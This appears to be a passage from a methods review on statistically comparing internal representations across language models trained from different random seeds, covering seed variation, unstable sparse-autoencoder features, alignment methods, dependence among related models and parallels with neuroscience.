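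Such variation is useful because a test for an association needs behaviour that varies. A researcher could train a probe for subjects and objects in each copy and correlate its accuracy with the copy's score on these sentences. However, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that did relatively well on such sentences and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. This means that gradually changing the weights from those of one group to those of the other produces networks that perform worse along the way. If there are really two groups, anything that differs between them will correlate with the behaviour across all 100 copies, even if it has nothing to do with grammar.

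Pretraining adds further variation. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 BERT models from scratch with different starting weights and data orders. They trained classifiers on each model to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was fairly steady, at 62.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.2. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between each system's tendency to link an occupation with male or female pronouns and the real share of men and women in it. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of the spread came from training the classifiers, but Sellam and colleagues attribute a large part to pretraining.

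van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was again mostly consistent, but the individual answers of two networks agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two networks choose the same option 62.5 per cent of the time.

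Two of the ten largest networks were outliers with sudden jumps in training error. Failed runs like these could create an association by themselves. Suppose eight networks vary randomly and independently on a representation score and a behaviour score, and two failed networks score six standard deviations lower on both. The expected correlation across the ten is about 0.85, which gives a BF10 of nearly 7 at τ = 0.3. That would be evidence that failed training harms both measures, but not evidence about how the measures are related in the eight normal networks.

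Recent results also suggest that the amount of variation depends on the behaviour. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested how well models learned grammar under 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training setup, with three seeds each. The gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, but exceeded 0.16 in a tenth of the cases.

Part of the variation may also be measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each trained 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's test-set error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but the paper estimates that an unlimited test set would reduce this to 0.21. The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Even a representation score that perfectly tracked the smaller model's true error rate could therefore correlate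 with its measured rate at only about 0.21/0.80, or 0.26. For the larger model, the limit is 0.93. A null result in the smaller model might mean only that its runs hardly differed in true error rate.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder's seed

Sparse autoencoders describe activations through features that people can often interpret. Like units, these features depend on a random seed, even when the network under study stays the same, so using them may not avoid the problem of matching units across networks.

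Paulo and Belrose trained several autoencoders on one network, using the same data in the same order and changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. Each autoencoder feature has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whichever direction was used for the pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

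By this standard, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42 per cent of them. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still be missing from another autoencoder.

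If a researcher finds a feature associated with deceptive answers, then trains another autoencoder and cannot find the feature in it, this is not evidence against the association, because the network hasn't changed and the relevant information may be spread over other features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that this happens often. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each of 16,384 features had a close match in the others. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Roughly half the features had one in at least 95 per cent, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the directions used for reconstruction to match.

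Taken together, the unstable features occupied almost the same subspace in each autoencoder, even though their individual directions differed, so they were not random. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues constructed artificial activations from 100 known features, of which 80 had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a given feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

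Removing unstable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they are active. A test for an association could therefore start with the stable features. If an unstable feature looks important, it would make more sense to test the subspace it belongs to, for example with a probe restricted to that subspace.

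The size of the autoencoder also affects how many features match across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 per cent matched with 512 features, 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. The largest autoencoder also allowed twice as many features to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose found that this lowers the overlap, so size may not account for the whole drop.

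### Ways to compare representations between networks

One remedy is to use measures that don't depend on how units are labelled. A representational dissimilarity matrix records how different a network's activations are for each pair of inputs. In the two-unit example, the distance between the activations for 2 and −3 is √13 in both networks, and swapping units or rotating the activations doesn't change it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1, is also unaffected by these changes. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare the layers within each of its models and found nearly the same pattern across three seeds.

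These measures work only if the important differences affect the overall arrangement of the activations. A feature that accounts for 1 per cent of the variance contributes only 1 per cent of the average squared distance between inputs, yet it could determine whether a model answers honestly. Two networks can therefore score as almost identical and still differ in the behaviour of interest.

The measures also produce one number for each pair of networks, and these pairs, like the pairs of languages in Rahbar's study, are not independent. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares ten seeds of each of its models, which form 45 pairs per model, and accounts for each network appearing in nine of them.

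Another approach is to align the networks first. A researcher can reorder one network's units to match another's, rotate its activations, or fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other. Reordering assumes that each unit has a counterpart, and rotation assumes that both networks contain the same information in the same geometric arrangement. A general linear map assumes much less, but its flexibility makes it easy to find a match where none exists.

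Suppose two networks have 768 units each and their activations are unrelated. A linear map fitted to 1,000 inputs will still seem to explain about 77 per cent of the variance, because it has 768 adjustable weights for each unit it predicts, but it will explain nothing on new inputs. Simple matching has the same problem, since with 100 inputs the best match for a unit among 1,000 unrelated ones will typically have a correlation of about 0.32.

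The bias is worse if the alignment uses the behaviour that the researcher wants to test, and even a single choice per network can be enough to cause this. For example, a researcher might study 20 networks in which a direction has no association with behaviour. The sign of the direction is arbitrary, so the researcher reverses it wherever this makes the correlation over 100 test inputs positive. The 20 correlations will then average about 0.08. Treating this as an ordinary average with τ = 0.3 gives a BF10 of about 42 in favour of an association. Choosing the signs on separate inputs removes the bias. Aligning the activations without using behaviour is also much safer, although networks will still look more alike on the inputs used for the alignment than on others.

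Shared dictionaries describe several sets of activations with one list of features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. But all of these features came from one network. To cover several networks, researchers can train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes activations from all of them at once. This assumes that the networks have features in common, and the training encourages shared features. Before treating a feature as the same in two networks, a researcher should check on new inputs that it is active in similar contexts and has similar effects on both networks' outputs.

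Researchers can also locate units by what they do. Neuroscientists often find language areas separately in each person by looking for places that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Researchers have used the same kind of contrast to find language-selective units in language models. The units can be in different positions in each network, as long as the same test identifies them.

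A set of units located by a contrast, such as sentences against lists of made-up words, seems the most natural equivalent of a brain region, but this approach assumes that a function belongs mainly to certain units and that the contrast isolates it. Sentences differ from lists of made-up words in grammar, meaning and how common the words are, so units in two networks could be selected for different reasons. A rule such as "take the 1 per cent of units with the largest difference" will return units from any network, including an untrained one. As with alignment, the inputs used to locate the units should be separate from those used to test their association with behaviour.

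For many questions, training a probe in each network is simpler than any of these methods. This also locates by function, but it finds a direction instead of a set of units. Matching is necessary when the claim is about parts, such as the claim that the same attention head causes the same mistakes in every network.

### What a set of networks represents

Researchers who compare trained networks must also decide what those networks are a sample of. Sellam and colleagues distinguish a particular trained model from the procedure that produced it. To test whether a deployed model's answers are associated with its internal truth score, researchers need many inputs to that model, and models trained from other random seeds are irrelevant. They need models from several seeds if they want to claim that the training procedure produces such an association.

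A claim about a procedure usually also covers inputs that were not tested. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias. The difference had a p-value of 0.132 when their method allowed for chance in the choice of both networks and occupations. Ignoring either source of chance made the evidence look stronger, as the p-value fell to 0.005 when they treated the occupations as fixed and to 0.053 when they treated the networks as fixed.

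Treating checkpoints, the versions of a network saved during training, as separate data points can produce a misleading correlation between probe scores and accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues found that both probe scores and accuracy on easier tasks improved greatly early in training, and two measures that both improve will correlate across checkpoints even if nothing else connects them. Comparing different seeds at the same checkpoint avoids this problem. In the PolyPythias project, which has 154 checkpoints for each run, this leaves ten networks of each size instead of more than a thousand checkpoints.

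Collections of publicly available models raise a different problem, because many are closely related. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly pairs of models distribute their attention over the tokens in a document, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-trained version | 12 | 0.968 |
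| Same family and data, different sizes | 22 | 0.889 |
| Same architecture, different developers | 28 | 0.788 |
| Different developers, data and tokenizers | 85 | 0.755 |

Pythia models that differed only in their seed agreed at 0.821, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the documents were longer. A model and its instruction-trained version are nearly duplicates by this measure. Models from different developers still agree quite well, perhaps because they all learn from similar text, so even they may not be fully independent.

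Suppose a study includes ten base models and their ten instruction-trained versions, and finds a correlation of 0.5 between a representation score and a behaviour score. With τ = 0.3, BF10 would be 3.0 if all 20 models were independent, but only 1.2 if each pair were so similar that it counted as one model. The right figure is probably in between, because instruction training can change behaviour considerably even when attention patterns hardly change.

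Relatedness between models can also create a correlation. If all the models in one family score high on both measures and all those in another score low, the correlation across both families will be strong, even if the measures are unrelated within each family. Hsu and colleagues' 14 variants came from just two families, so family differences could explain their result. Biologists have a similar problem when they compare species, since related species inherit many traits together. A multilevel model with a term for each family helps, but two families are too few to estimate how much families vary.

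Networks trained from different random seeds are nearly independent, but they support only a narrow conclusion. An association across ten Pythia seeds applies to that architecture and training data, and it may not hold for models trained on different data. The best evidence for a general claim would come from several seeds in each of many model families. Nobody seems to have this for large models, and most of the largest have only one training run. The main obstacle is computing power. Each of the MultiBERTs took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips, and van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because larger models required too much computation.

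### Where networks are easier to study than brains

Networks are also much easier to measure than brains. A researcher can record every activation of every unit, whereas a single MRI voxel combines signals from a vast number of cells. Running the same input twice gives the same activations, apart from small rounding errors on some hardware. Repeated brain scans vary more because people get tired, move in the scanner and remember the previous trial.

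Bzdok, Floris and Marquand (2019), in *Analyzing Brain Circuits in Population Neuroscience*, argue that brain researchers should separate real variation between people from measurement uncertainty, and that Bayesian models are well suited to this. With networks, researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using more prompts, which can make each network's scores almost as precise as they like. The remaining variation is then mostly between networks. Bzdok and colleagues also describe how head movements in the scanner produced false patterns of connectivity in studies of autism. Prompt length or word frequency can mislead researchers who study networks in similar, though not identical, ways.

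Interventions are also easier in networks than in brains. Besides changing activations, a researcher can copy a network and train the copy differently, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Sellam and colleagues copied each of their 25 models and trained the copies further on text with some of the male and female pronouns swapped. The measure of gender bias fell from 0.42 to 0.26 on average (p = 0.001). The scores of the original and altered models overlapped considerably, but comparing each model with its own copy made the change much clearer.

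Shared anatomy also has limits as a way to match parts across brains. Wang and colleagues let each person's wiring vary at random, partly because earlier research had found that brain regions connect very differently from person to person. Bzdok and colleagues describe these patterns of connection as "fingerprints" that help to predict differences in cognition. Two people can have the same region in the same place and use it somewhat differently, which is why neuroscientists locate language areas person by person. Human brains have no common list of individual cells either.

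Separately trained networks also have some parts that correspond. If they have the same architecture, layer 7 comes between layers 6 and 8 in each of them, and if they use the same tokenizer, they have the same input tokens and possible outputs. Brains and networks therefore differ only in how well their parts can be matched, and the size of that difference depends on how closely related the networks are. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies all started from the same pretrained weights, so unit 1 probably had much the same role in each of them after a short period of further training, which is a closer match than any brain atlas can provide between two people.
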